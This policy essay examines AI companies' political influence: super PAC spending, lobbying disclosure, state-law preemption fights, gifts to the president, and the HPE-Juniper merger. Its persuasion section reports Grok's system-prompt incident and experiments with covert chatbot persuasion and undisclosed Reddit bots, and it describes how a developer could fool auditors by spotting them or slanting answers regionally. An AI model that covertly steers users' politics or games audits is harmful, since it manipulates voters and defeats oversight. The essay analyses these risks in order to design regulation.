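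The free-speech objection to tracing is serious. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, a civil-rights group whose members could have lost their jobs or been attacked. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities report their main donors to the state. Someone who pays for advertisements against an administration's AI policy today might reasonably fear losing a government contract, as Anthropic's experience shows. A high disclosure threshold would protect ordinary donors, and a judge could exempt a group that showed a real danger of reprisals. Courts have generally accepted disclosure of election spending, and even Kavanaugh's opinion relies on it.

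Public funding adds speech instead of restricting it. New York City gives participating candidates $8 for every $1 of a resident's small donation, so a $10 gift is worth $90. Seattle sends residents four $25 vouchers to give to local candidates. Such schemes help a candidate answer a super PAC, but in 2011 the Supreme Court barred Arizona from giving publicly funded candidates extra money when their opponents or outside groups spent more. A candidate with $1 million in public funds would still have struggled to answer $8 million spent on attacks.

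Caps on gifts to super PACs would go further if courts allowed them. Maine's voters approved a $5,000 limit in 2024 by about three to one, but a federal judge blocked it in July 2025. Supporters argue that a politician can sell a favour for a super PAC donation as easily as for a direct gift, even if the super PAC then spends the money independently. That argument relies on the Supreme Court's definition of corruption, so it has a better chance than one about equality. A cap would stop rich donors from pooling their money and make them more visible, but under *Buckley* Brockman could still spend $25 million on advertisements in his own name.

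Only a constitutional amendment, or a very different Supreme Court, would allow limits like Britain's. In 2014 an amendment to permit them won 54 votes in the Senate, 13 short of two-thirds. Opponents argue that incumbents would write the limits and tend to set them too low for challengers to become known. *First Amendment wins at Supreme Court to the horror of liberal justices* (Bolster and von Spakovsky, 2026) defends unlimited party spending on candidates as common sense. The AI contest gives opponents another argument, because a strict cap would have restricted both Public First and Leading the Future, while leaving the owners of newspapers and social networks free to spend any amount promoting their views.

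Congress should start by requiring 48-hour reports and tracing large gifts. These rules would survive in court more easily than a cap and would apply equally to both networks. States that want to test *SpeechNow* should keep doing so, with a limit well above $5,000 so that a court can't dismiss it as an attempt to silence small groups. A limit of $100,000 per donor would still have cut the $75 million from Leading the Future's four largest donors to $400,000.

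## Making lobbying visible and limiting its reach

Companies that back losing candidates can still lobby the winners. Lobbying means contacting officials, or paying someone else to do so, to influence government decisions. American law relies on disclosure instead of spending limits, so its usefulness depends on what information companies must report.

### Who must register and what they report

Under US federal law, employees count as lobbyists only if they make at least two lobbying contacts and spend 20% or more of their time on lobbying in a quarter, as the lawyer Gross (2025) explains. Their employer must then register within 45 days. Under guidance from the Clerk of the House, organisations that spend no more than $16,000 a quarter are exempt, and lobbying firms need not register for clients who pay $3,500 or less. Any serious lobbying operation exceeds those sums, so the time test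 matters most. An executive who works 500 hours a quarter can spend 99 of them on lobbying without counting as a lobbyist. A chief executive can therefore meet senators every month and never be named in a filing.

Registered companies report quarterly how much they spent, which bills and subjects they lobbied on, which chambers and agencies they contacted, and which lobbyists they used. They don't have to name the officials, give the dates of meetings or say what they asked for. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, and that export controls were among their subjects. Anthropic wants those controls tightened, but readers have to learn that from other sources.

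The EU's Transparency Register has no spending threshold. Registration is nominally voluntary, but managers at the European Commission may meet only registered lobbyists and must publish each meeting within two weeks. Members of the European Parliament publish their meetings too. Registrants estimate their own annual costs, and the heaviest penalty for submitting misleading information is removal from the register.

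| Activity | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting an official | The filing names the chamber or agency | The official publishes the meeting |
| Strategic advice from someone who contacts no officials | The adviser stays unnamed | Generally counts if it aims to influence policy |
| Funded research | Counts only if it supports a lobbying contact | Counts if the funder commissioned it to influence policy |
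| Trade groups | Most members stay unnamed | The group and its members declare the link |
| A temporary government post | Not lobbying | Not lobbying |

Former officials use the gap in lobbying rules to give strategic advice without registering as lobbyists. Former Senate Democratic leader Tom Daschle advised companies on policy for about a decade before he registered in 2016.

Trade groups' filings reveal more about how much they spend on lobbying than about which companies are behind it. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* describes a rule requiring registrants to name affiliated organisations that contribute more than $5,000 a quarter, but the rule covers only those that also help to direct the lobbying. The Data Center Coalition, which represents data-centre developers, nearly tripled its spending from $125,000 to $360,000 between the second and third quarters of 2025, according to OpenSecrets.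 Its filings do not show which members wanted the increase. Some charities can also use tax-law definitions under which fewer contacts with executive agencies count as lobbying, as Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds* (2025) explains.

A temporary government post gives an industry figure more access than a lobbyist has. A "special government employee" may work for the government for up to 130 days a year, about half of all working days, and keep a private job. President Trump's AI adviser, the venture capitalist David Sacks, took his post on these terms in 2025. A criminal statute bars officials from decisions that affect their own investments, but the White House gave Sacks waivers. In November 2025, The New York Times counted 449 AI-related holdings among his investments. Sacks disputed the paper's account and said he had sold what the ethics rules required. Both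 accounts may be accurate, because a waiver makes it legal to keep a stake that might still influence a decision.

### What the companies spend

| Company | Average quarter in 2024 | Latest quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $6.1 million | $5.9 million (July to September 2026) | Down 3% |
| Anthropic | $0.18 million | $1.97 million (April to June 2026) | 11 times as much |
| Nvidia | $0.16 million | $1.25 million (April to June 2026) | 8 times as much |
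| OpenAI | $0.44 million | $1.2 million (April to June 2026) | Nearly 3 times as much |

The latest figure for Meta comes from Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. The other three come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, which puts the cloud company Oracle at $2 million. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that in 2025 Amazon spent $17.9 million, Alphabet $13.1 million and Microsoft $9.4 million. These three companies already had large lobbying operations in 2024, so the fastest growth has come from newcomers.

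Sources conflict on lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. The Albanian news site 24 Orë (2026) gave nearly $6 million for the same companies. POGO's figures also imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while the companies' totals in the table add up to $4.4 million. Double counting is one likely explanation, because a company's own report already includes what it pays outside firms, and those firms report the same money as income.

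More than 3,500 people, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on AI in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. Not all worked for technology companies. Bloomberg Government found that the record industry's trade association paid its lobbyists more than $1 million that year, mainly to protect copyright.

These sums are small for the companies. OpenAI's second-quarter lobbying cost about as much as 13 minutes of computing at the rate it planned to spend on compute in 2026. A tax or a modest cap on lobbying budgets would therefore restrain frontier developers less than it would restrain their poorer critics.

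### The attempt to override state AI laws

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws on a subject it has the power to regulate. AI companies have wanted it to preempt state AI laws because states began to regulate AI first, and complying with one national rule is cheaper than complying with many state ones.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | The House votes to stop states enforcing AI laws for ten years, and Senate sponsors tie a version to broadband grants | The Senate removes it by 99 votes to 1 |
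| November 2025 | Republican leaders look for another bill to carry the idea | Negotiators leave it out of the annual defence bill |
| December 11, 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14365 | The Justice Department forms a task force to sue states, and states with "onerous" AI laws risk losing some broadband money |
| March 20, 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has passed no such law |
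| June 4, 2026 | A bipartisan House draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of leading developers | House Democrats reject it within hours |
| July 1, 2026 | The FTC proposes a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI rules | Still a proposal in late November |
| November 19, 2026 | Representative Lori Trahan revises the FRONTIER Act | Stronger state laws would survive; Congress has not passed it |

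*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes the second attempt at preemption. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) covers the reaction to the June draft, which labour unions and consumer groups also opposed. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

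Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the later steps. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the President nor the FTC can cancel a state law. EPIC is right that the President cannot do so alone, but the executive order does not claim to cancel any state law and relies on lawsuits and the threat to withhold money. Whether the FTC's theory holds depends on what Congress has authorised the agency to do, and no court has ruled on that.

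As written, the FRONTIER Act, from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's revision would make the federal rules a minimum. If federal law required incident reports within ten days, a state could demand them within three but could not allow 15. A state law that demanded faster reports from fewer companies would be harder to judge, and the outcome would depend on who decides which law is "more protective". Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), so a federal minimum now looks more likely than a freeze on new state duties.

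### Who asked for what

In March 2025, OpenAI publicly asked the White House for a federal framework that would override state laws, and offered voluntary cooperation in return. Google also publicly asked for preemption that month. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* lists Meta and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as opponents of state AI rules too. In June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass the proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules. Anthropic opposed the ban, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the New York Times that it was too blunt while no federal standard existed.

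On state laws, then, the private requests mostly matched the public ones, but in two other episodes they differed. In 2023, while Sam Altman was calling for AI regulation around the world, Time magazine obtained documents showing that OpenAI had asked European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk under the AI Act. In 2026, companies reportedly asked Washington for a broader antitrust exemption than the narrow one Amodei had publicly proposed. Reporters found the first difference only because EU law let them request the Commission's documents. The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not Congress.

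The sequence of events doesn't prove that the executive order resulted from lobbying. In July 2025 several of the largest corporate lobbies in Washington wanted the ten-year ban and lost in a nearly unanimous vote. The vote exaggerates the opposition, because supporters of the ban joined the majority once they knew they had lost. Republican governors, state attorneys general and the music industry had all fought the ban. The President and Sacks already favoured light regulation, so they might have issued the order without any company asking.

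Colorado's experience is similarly ambiguous. The Justice Department and xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 the governor signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. But the governor had asked for changes when he signed the original law, and Colorado had already postponed it in 2025, so the lawsuits were probably one of several causes.

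Lobbyists can stop a bill more easily than they can pass one. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Fast-tracking a bill in the Senate normally requires every senator's consent, so opponents need only one ally to block it. A federal law overriding state laws needs a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate. This difference could explain why the industry has prevented binding federal rules but has not removed state ones, even if it had the same influence in both fights.

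Not all AI lobbyists want less regulation. Anthropic now outspends OpenAI and supports some binding rules, so an AI safety campaigner was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money" is on the side of no regulation. But the rules Anthropic supports would also bind its competitors, so officials should examine its requests as carefully as anyone else's.

### Gifts outside lobbying and campaign law

A company can also give money to causes a president cares about. Presidential inaugural committees may accept unlimited sums from American companies and individuals. They must name donors of $200 or more within 90 days of the inauguration, but they don't have to disclose how they spent the money or what they did with any surplus. Trump's 2025 committee raised about $239 million, a record. Meta, Amazon, Google and Nvidia each gave $1 million, as did Altman personally. These gifts come after the election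 and can't affect its result, so the usual justification for protecting campaign money as political speech is weak here.

Disclosure is even weaker for the White House ballroom, which Trump said private donors would pay for. In October 2025 the White House published a list of donors that included Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft but did not say how much each had given. A court filing made one amount public, the $22 million that went to the ballroom from YouTube's settlement of a lawsuit Trump had brought over the suspension of his account. That is two-thirds more than Alphabet, which owns Google and YouTube, spent on lobbying in 2025, and it counts as neither lobbying nor a campaign contribution.

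Google was defending two federal antitrust cases when it settled. Nothing public shows that the payment affected either case, and the government has appealed for a stronger remedy in one of them. Bribery law would require proof of an exchange, which is hard to get when a donor only hopes for goodwill. A simpler rule would forbid gifts to official building projects and inaugural committees from any company with a merger, licence, contract bid or lawsuit pending with the federal government. It would bar almost every large AI company from making these gifts, which is a good reason to adopt it.

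### Reforms, and the right to petition

The First Amendment protects companies' right to petition the government, and lawmakers need information that developers have. Only the developer can say how its unreleased model behaved in testing, and an official who refused to meet developers might write a rule that nobody could follow. These are strong arguments against banning lobbying or restricting who may speak to officials, but they don't justify secret meetings. The Supreme Court upheld compulsory disclosure in *United States v. Harriss* (1954), though it read the law narrowly, as covering direct contact with Congress. A rule requiring disclosure of meetings should therefore survive a challenge more easily than one that covers every policy paper a company has funded.

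Contact logs would add the most transparency for the least effort. Each entry would give the date, the people present, the subject and the change requested. Canada already requires monthly reports of many meetings with senior officials, and in January 2026 it cut its registration threshold from 32 to eight hours of lobbying in four weeks (Ganguly, *When “Business as Usual” Becomes Lobbying*, 2026). The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory used European logs to show that industry took part in 84 of the 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023. The count can't show who persuaded whom, but officials could use it to see whom they had neglected. People may move sensitive conversations to private calls, so the logs should also cover calls and messages, with delayed publication for genuine security matters and an exception for whistleblowers.

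Cooling-off periods temporarily bar former officials from lobbying their old colleagues. Former senators must wait two years, while former House members and many senior officials wait one. A special government employee who served fewer than 60 days is exempt from the one-year wait. Research suggests that these bans address a real problem. In 2012 the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Their knowledge of policy had not changed, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. But American bans mostly cover contact with officials, so a former official can advise a company from the first day. Longer bans, though, would deter engineers from joining the government. Congress could keep the general ban at one year and extend it to three years,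 including paid advice, for anyone who decided on a particular developer's licence, contract or model approval.

Waivers are the weak point in conflict-of-interest rules for temporary advisers. Officials with power over AI policy should sell their stakes in AI companies or stay out of decisions that affect those companies, however short their appointment. If the White House still grants a waiver, it should publish the adviser's holdings and its reasons for the waiver before the adviser starts work. Some good candidates would refuse these terms, but the government could still consult them openly as outside experts with no authority over staff or policy.

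Independent technical staff would help lawmakers use developers' expertise without depending on it. Congress had such staff in its Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, when it closed the office to save about $22 million a year. That is roughly $48 million in today's money, less than twice what Meta spent on lobbying in 2025. Critics complained that the office's reports often arrived too late for the vote, and the pace of AI would make that problem worse. A new office would need to answer urgent questions within weeks and have a legal right to see developers' confidential test results. Legislators could still ignore its advice, but they could no longer claim that only the developer understood its model.

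## Regulating political persuasion by AI systems

Campaign-finance and lobbying laws regulate political spending, so they could miss a company that influences politics through its own product. A developer whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users could promote a party or policy without buying an advertisement or hiring a lobbyist. It would only need to train the model to favour one side, or instruct it to do so in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation.

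Slanting an AI system's political answers would cost its developer very little. At the list price of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a 400-token answer costs 0.4 cents, so ten million slanted answers would cost $40,000. Leading the Future spent about 200 times as much against Alex Bores. If users would have asked the questions anyway, the slant would add almost nothing to the developer's costs.

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began inserting claims about a supposed white genocide in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Users noticed almost immediately. A subtler instruction would be harder to notice but would probably also persuade fewer people.

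### What the experiments measured

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments, first reported in June, with 6,923 people. In the main one, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved them 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, four of whom were world champions, although the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In a later experiment, AI moved participants 5.9 points further than 19 professional canvassers did.

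AI also outperformed the canvassers at raising real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with a conversation about another topic, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Users therefore can't be relied on to filter out a developer's errors or its propaganda.

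In a study in *Nature*, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters' support 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI, a think tank. That was roughly four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found, in experiments with 19,145 people, that leading models outperformed campaign advertisements.

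In all these studies, researchers arranged the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead let people choose their own subjects. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of these finished with one openly persuasive conversation.

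The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts would have been 1 and 21 percentage points. The margin of error on the one-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on such a vote could be zero.

Covert persuasion failed partly because the chatbot rarely had the chance to attempt it. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject. Among those who did, the estimated effect was about a fifth of that of an open conversation, so a passing mention is also much less persuasive than a full discussion. Users in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, which gives companies a commercial reason not to try covert persuasion.

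### How far the results predict votes

None of these experiments counted actual votes. The 21-point shift comes from answers people gave immediately after the conversation, and such effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 21-point shift faded by the same proportion, about three points would remain.

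Universal basic income was also an easy subject for persuasion, because few Americans have firm views on it. Most voters in a general election already support a party, and ordinary campaigning barely changes their minds.

Political conversations with chatbots are rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. But the share of users who ever ask for one is larger. At that rate, if a typical user had 200 conversations during a campaign, about 2% of users would ask at some point.

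A small effect could still decide a close race. If half of a state's voters used one company's chatbot and its covert arguments moved 1% of them from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by one point, slightly more than Donald Trump's margin in Wisconsin in 2024. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that one chatbot is dominant and that voters are as easy to persuade about candidates as about basic income.

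Open political advice from chatbots is a greater risk than hidden political messages, because a user who asks whom to vote for has already started the kind of conversation in which AI persuades best. *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (Javaid, 2026) reported that some voters were doing this before the midterms. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cited a Pew survey showing that about half of American adults use chatbots and 42% of those users search for information with them. It also found chatbots recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong. Regulators should therefore examine answers to political questions before they look for hidden messages in answers on other topics, such as recipes.

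### Whether American election law applies

No court has decided how federal election law treats a chatbot's political answers. The last column below is inference from the existing rules.

| Question | Existing law | Inference for a slanted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a corporate contribution? | Anything of value given to influence a federal election counts, but activity with a genuine commercial purpose does not | Usually not, unless evidence shows an electoral purpose |
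| Is it an independent expenditure? | The message must expressly support or oppose an identified candidate | "Vote for Smith" might qualify; a slanted account of tax policy would not |
| Does the press exemption cover it? | News, commentary and editorials are exempt if they come from a press organisation that no party or candidate controls | Unsettled |
| Must it carry a label? | Political committees must label their public messages, and others must label paid express advocacy | Not when the answer appears in the developer's own app |
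| Who must prove intent? | The FEC needs reason to believe a violation occurred before it investigates | Probably an employee or someone with internal documents |

The closest precedent on contributions concerns Gmail's spam filter. In March 2022, researchers at North Carolina State University reported that during the 2020 campaign Gmail had sent 67.6% of Republican campaign emails to spam and 8.2% of Democratic ones, in accounts whose owners never opened their mail. Republican committees complained that Google had made an illegal corporate contribution to Joe Biden. The FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2023) rejected the complaint because Google credibly claimed that it filtered spam for commercial reasons. The filtering could still be commercial if it benefited one candidate, and the difference in treatment did not prove a political purpose. The commissioners voted 6–0, according to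 the FEC's *MUR #7991*.

The decision was reasonable for Gmail, since Microsoft's Outlook treated Democrats' emails worse than Republicans'. But it would also protect an AI developer with a plausible business reason for its model's slant, such as avoiding answers that offend customers. A complaint would be stronger if an internal instruction named a candidate and had no benefit for users. Even if a campaign had asked for the slant, the FEC's rule on coordinated communications might not apply, because it mostly covers paid advertising and excludes what a company publishes on its own site. A custom persuasion bot given to a campaign for free would much more clearly be a contribution.

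Treating an AI system's answer as an independent expenditure would achieve little, because corporations may spend unlimited amounts on independent expenditures. The developer would have to report the spending, but that might be only $40,000 for ten million answers.

The press exemption could remove even that duty. A federal court ruled in a 1981 case about *Reader's Digest* that the exemption depends on whether a publisher is acting as a press organisation, and in 2006 the FEC extended it to online publishers. A chatbot summarises the news for the public, as a newspaper does, but it writes private answers on request and is mostly used for other tasks. A newspaper's own chatbot would have a stronger claim to the exemption than ChatGPT.

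Any stricter rule would face a free-speech challenge. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) argues that Supreme Court rulings on video games and social-media feeds also protect model output. In the social-media ruling, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court left open how it would treat algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, that a chatbot's output was speech. If an executive deliberately ordered a model to favour a party, that order would be the best evidence of an electoral purpose, but it would also give the company its best constitutional defence, because it looks most like an editor's choice.

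Outsiders can measure slant but can rarely show why it exists. The FEC could demand internal messages only after voting to investigate, and it can be slow to act on complaints. In August 2025 a Democratic super PAC complained to the FEC that a broadcaster had given Republican committees illegally discounted advertising, and it sued six months later because the FEC had not acted (FEC, 2026).

Consumer law may be a quicker route, because the FTC can usually prove deception without proving intent. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026), which addresses state AI laws, would also treat undisclosed ideological steering as potentially deceptive. According to the law firm Steptoe, this includes a developer's pursuit of its own policy preferences. A company may be able to avoid liability by describing its model's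 aims truthfully, for example by disclosing that its chatbot is conservative or socialist.

### European advertising rules and American deepfake laws

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 10, 2025. Each advertisement must carry a label that states who sponsored it, any election it concerns and whether it was targeted. Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only if those people have given explicit consent for that purpose. Fines can reach 6% of annual worldwide turnover.

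Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU before its rules on them took effect, complaining that the rules were unworkable or too uncertain. The withdrawal reduced paid influence on their platforms but also deprived small parties and campaign groups of a cheap way to reach voters. It did not affect unpaid posts or chatbot answers, so the companies' own products now compete with fewer paid messages whose sponsors voters could identify.

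The regulation may cover some chatbot output, because its definition includes messages produced in-house, without outside payment, if they are "liable and designed" to influence an election or legislation. A developer that secretly told its model to oppose an AI bill might meet that definition, although no court has said so and an enforcer would have to show that the messages were designed to influence the legislation. American law on independent expenditures would not apply, because the messages concern a bill rather than a candidate.

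More than half of American states have laws on synthetic media in elections, usually called deepfake laws. Some ban deceptive fakes of candidates close to an election, while others require a label. A June 2026 complaint in Michigan accused a political committee of running an AI-made advertisement against a congressional candidate without the required disclosure, according to States Newsroom's *Brink attacks Maasdam after supporter files complaint over alleged AI use* (2026).

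Bans on deceptive election content have done badly in court when judges have ruled on whether they are lawful. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws after challengers including the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. The judge found that the ban on deceptive election content violated the First Amendment, and that the law requiring large platforms to remove such content conflicted with a federal statute protecting them from liability for users' posts. In January 2025 another federal judge declined to suspend Minnesota's ban, but only because one challenger's work fell outside the law and the other had waited too long. Requiring labels is legally safer, though requiring a label so large that it ruins a parody can also be unconstitutional.

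Federal law is narrower. In September 2024 the FEC declined to write new rules on AI in campaign advertisements and said that its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies, according to its *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). That ban mainly concerns campaigns that pretend to speak for an opponent. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, OpenAI supports a bill against knowingly distributing deceptive AI content about federal candidates. The bill would not stop a chatbot from giving slanted advice in its own name, so it would place little burden on OpenAI.

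### Audits, disclosure and bans

Independent audits can detect slant without determining whether it was intended. An auditor sends a model matched requests, such as for the best case for a Republican tax plan and for a Democratic one, and compares the quality of the answers and the model's willingness to help. If an even-handed model would do better for each party in half of the pairs, each party's share in a test of 1,000 pairs should normally fall between 47% and 53%. A share of 58% for one party would be strong evidence of slant.

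Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of this kind on six models. It is a useful start, but Anthropic chose the questions and judged its own product. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on an outside audit by Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions on many subjects to four chatbots. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources. An answer could fail for a weak source as well as for partisanship, so that figure does not measure slant. The finding that nearly 36% contained a factual error is more informative.

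A developer could evade an audit by recognising the auditor and changing the model's answers, or by slanting answers only for users in one state. Auditors therefore need accounts in many places that look like ordinary users' accounts. They should also test whether a model treats similar requests equally, without requiring equal conclusions. If one candidate lies about the date of an election, for example, an answer that gives both candidates' claims equal weight would be wrong.

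Disclosing a model's instructions would also let outsiders see how its developer told it to behave. xAI published Grok's system prompts after the South Africa episode, so when Grok posted antisemitic messages that July, outsiders could see that a recent prompt had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. But a published prompt does not show what a company taught the model in training, so the law should also require developers to publish any training objective concerning parties, candidates, ballot measures or pending bills. An enforcer could then punish a false disclosure without proving that the company meant to change an election.

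Disclosure to users should cover more than the fact that AI wrote a message. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which such labels did not change how persuasive the messages were, even though most participants believed the labels. Velez and colleagues cite another study that found models are less persuasive when people see them as politically biased. A notice that a company has told its chatbot to support a particular bill should therefore work better than a general AI label.

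Bans on covert persuasion work best against bots that pretend to be human. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments and tailored replies to users' inferred politics. Since 2019 California has banned bots that hide that they are artificial to influence a vote, but an ordinary chatbot doesn't hide what it is. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Both would be hard to prove from a one-point change in opinion. A ban on secret instructions to favour a named candidate would be easier to apply, though American courts might reject it.

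All these measures risk letting officials decide which political answers are acceptable, and some officials have already tried to do so. Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025 President Trump barred federal agencies from buying AI that sacrifices accuracy to "ideological agendas", and named diversity programmes as a threat. That month Missouri's attorney general sent letters demanding information from four companies after their chatbots gave answers he disliked when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, according to the Missouri Attorney General's Office. Such a ranking has no correct answer that a court could check. The New Republic credits such pressure for Meta's boast that its Llama 4 model leaned politically about as much as Grok, but Meta made that boast three months before the order and the letters.

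The FTC's proposal carries the same risk, because the agency would have to decide what counts as an ideological distortion. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) objected that the proposal threatens free speech, exceeds the agency's authority and invites informal pressure on developers. Their objection is stronger when the FTC would judge the politics of an answer than when a company has lied about the instructions it gives its AI system.

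Congress should require developers to disclose political instructions and give several independent auditors access to their models. The auditors should be free to choose their own tests and publish conflicting results. No agency should certify a model as neutral or require approved political answers as a condition of a contract. Officials should have to publish their requests to developers about political output. FIRE, a free-speech group, has proposed a similar rule for federal officials' contacts with chatbot companies about moderating content.

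## Joining the three bodies of law

In June 2025 the US Justice Department settled a merger case after politically connected lobbyists had argued, among other things, that the merger would help the United States compete with China. The companies sold networking equipment rather than frontier AI models, but few recent cases show as clearly how competition law, national security and lobbying can all be involved in a single decision.

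### The Hewlett Packard Enterprise-Juniper merger

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed in January 2024 to buy its rival Juniper Networks for $14 billion. A year later the Justice Department sued to stop the deal. *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

HPE and Juniper were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organisations. They and the market leader, Cisco, held over 70% of the market. Juniper had raised its North American share from 1.7% in 2019 to 10.7% in 2024, partly by using AI to manage networks. HPE had about 16%, so the merger would add roughly 2 × 16 × 10.7, or 342 points, to the HHI. The department's expert put the increase at 343 and the resulting index at 3,874, far above the level at which the agencies presume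 harm. The merged firm's share, 26.7%, was below the 30% that the Supreme Court in 1963 treated as a threat to competition.

In January 2025 HPE hired three advisers to lobby the administration. William Levi had helped pick candidates for senior posts at the Justice Department. Mike Davis was a friend of Gail Slater, who soon became head of its Antitrust Division. Arthur Schwartz reportedly had connections to the Vice President and the director of the CIA. HPE offered to license some of Juniper's AI software. It also offered to invest more than $70 billion in the United States, which was unrelated to competition in wireless networks. Slater's staff wanted HPE to sell Juniper's whole wireless business for large organisations, but HPE refused.

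Schwartz and an HPE executive meanwhile took their argument to the CIA's deputy director and a senior Pentagon official. In June HPE bypassed Slater and appealed to the Justice Department's chief of staff, Chad Mizelle, and to Stanley Woodward, then acting associate attorney general. Woodward settled the case less than two weeks before trial.

HPE agreed to sell Instant On, a product line aimed mainly at smaller businesses, and to license the source code behind Juniper's AI tools. Instant On had 0.1% of the market, so selling it would undo about 5 of the 343 points. The licence could matter more. Its buyer would get technology that had made Juniper a threat and could take on up to 30 of Juniper's engineers, though HPE would keep using the same code.

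### The security argument and the dismissals

Officials told Axios' *Scoop* (2025) that intelligence agencies had persuaded the department to allow the merger in order to counter Huawei. A source told Fortune (2025) that the merged company would be a "bulwark" in countries where Huawei might otherwise win because it sells a complete set of equipment.

That benefit is plausible abroad, but the lawsuit concerned the American market, where government restrictions already keep out most Huawei equipment. The Antitrust Division's proposal would have let HPE keep all of Juniper except the wireless business, and so perhaps most of the benefit. HPE replied that it could not separate that business from the rest, and the states that later challenged the settlement did not seriously dispute this.

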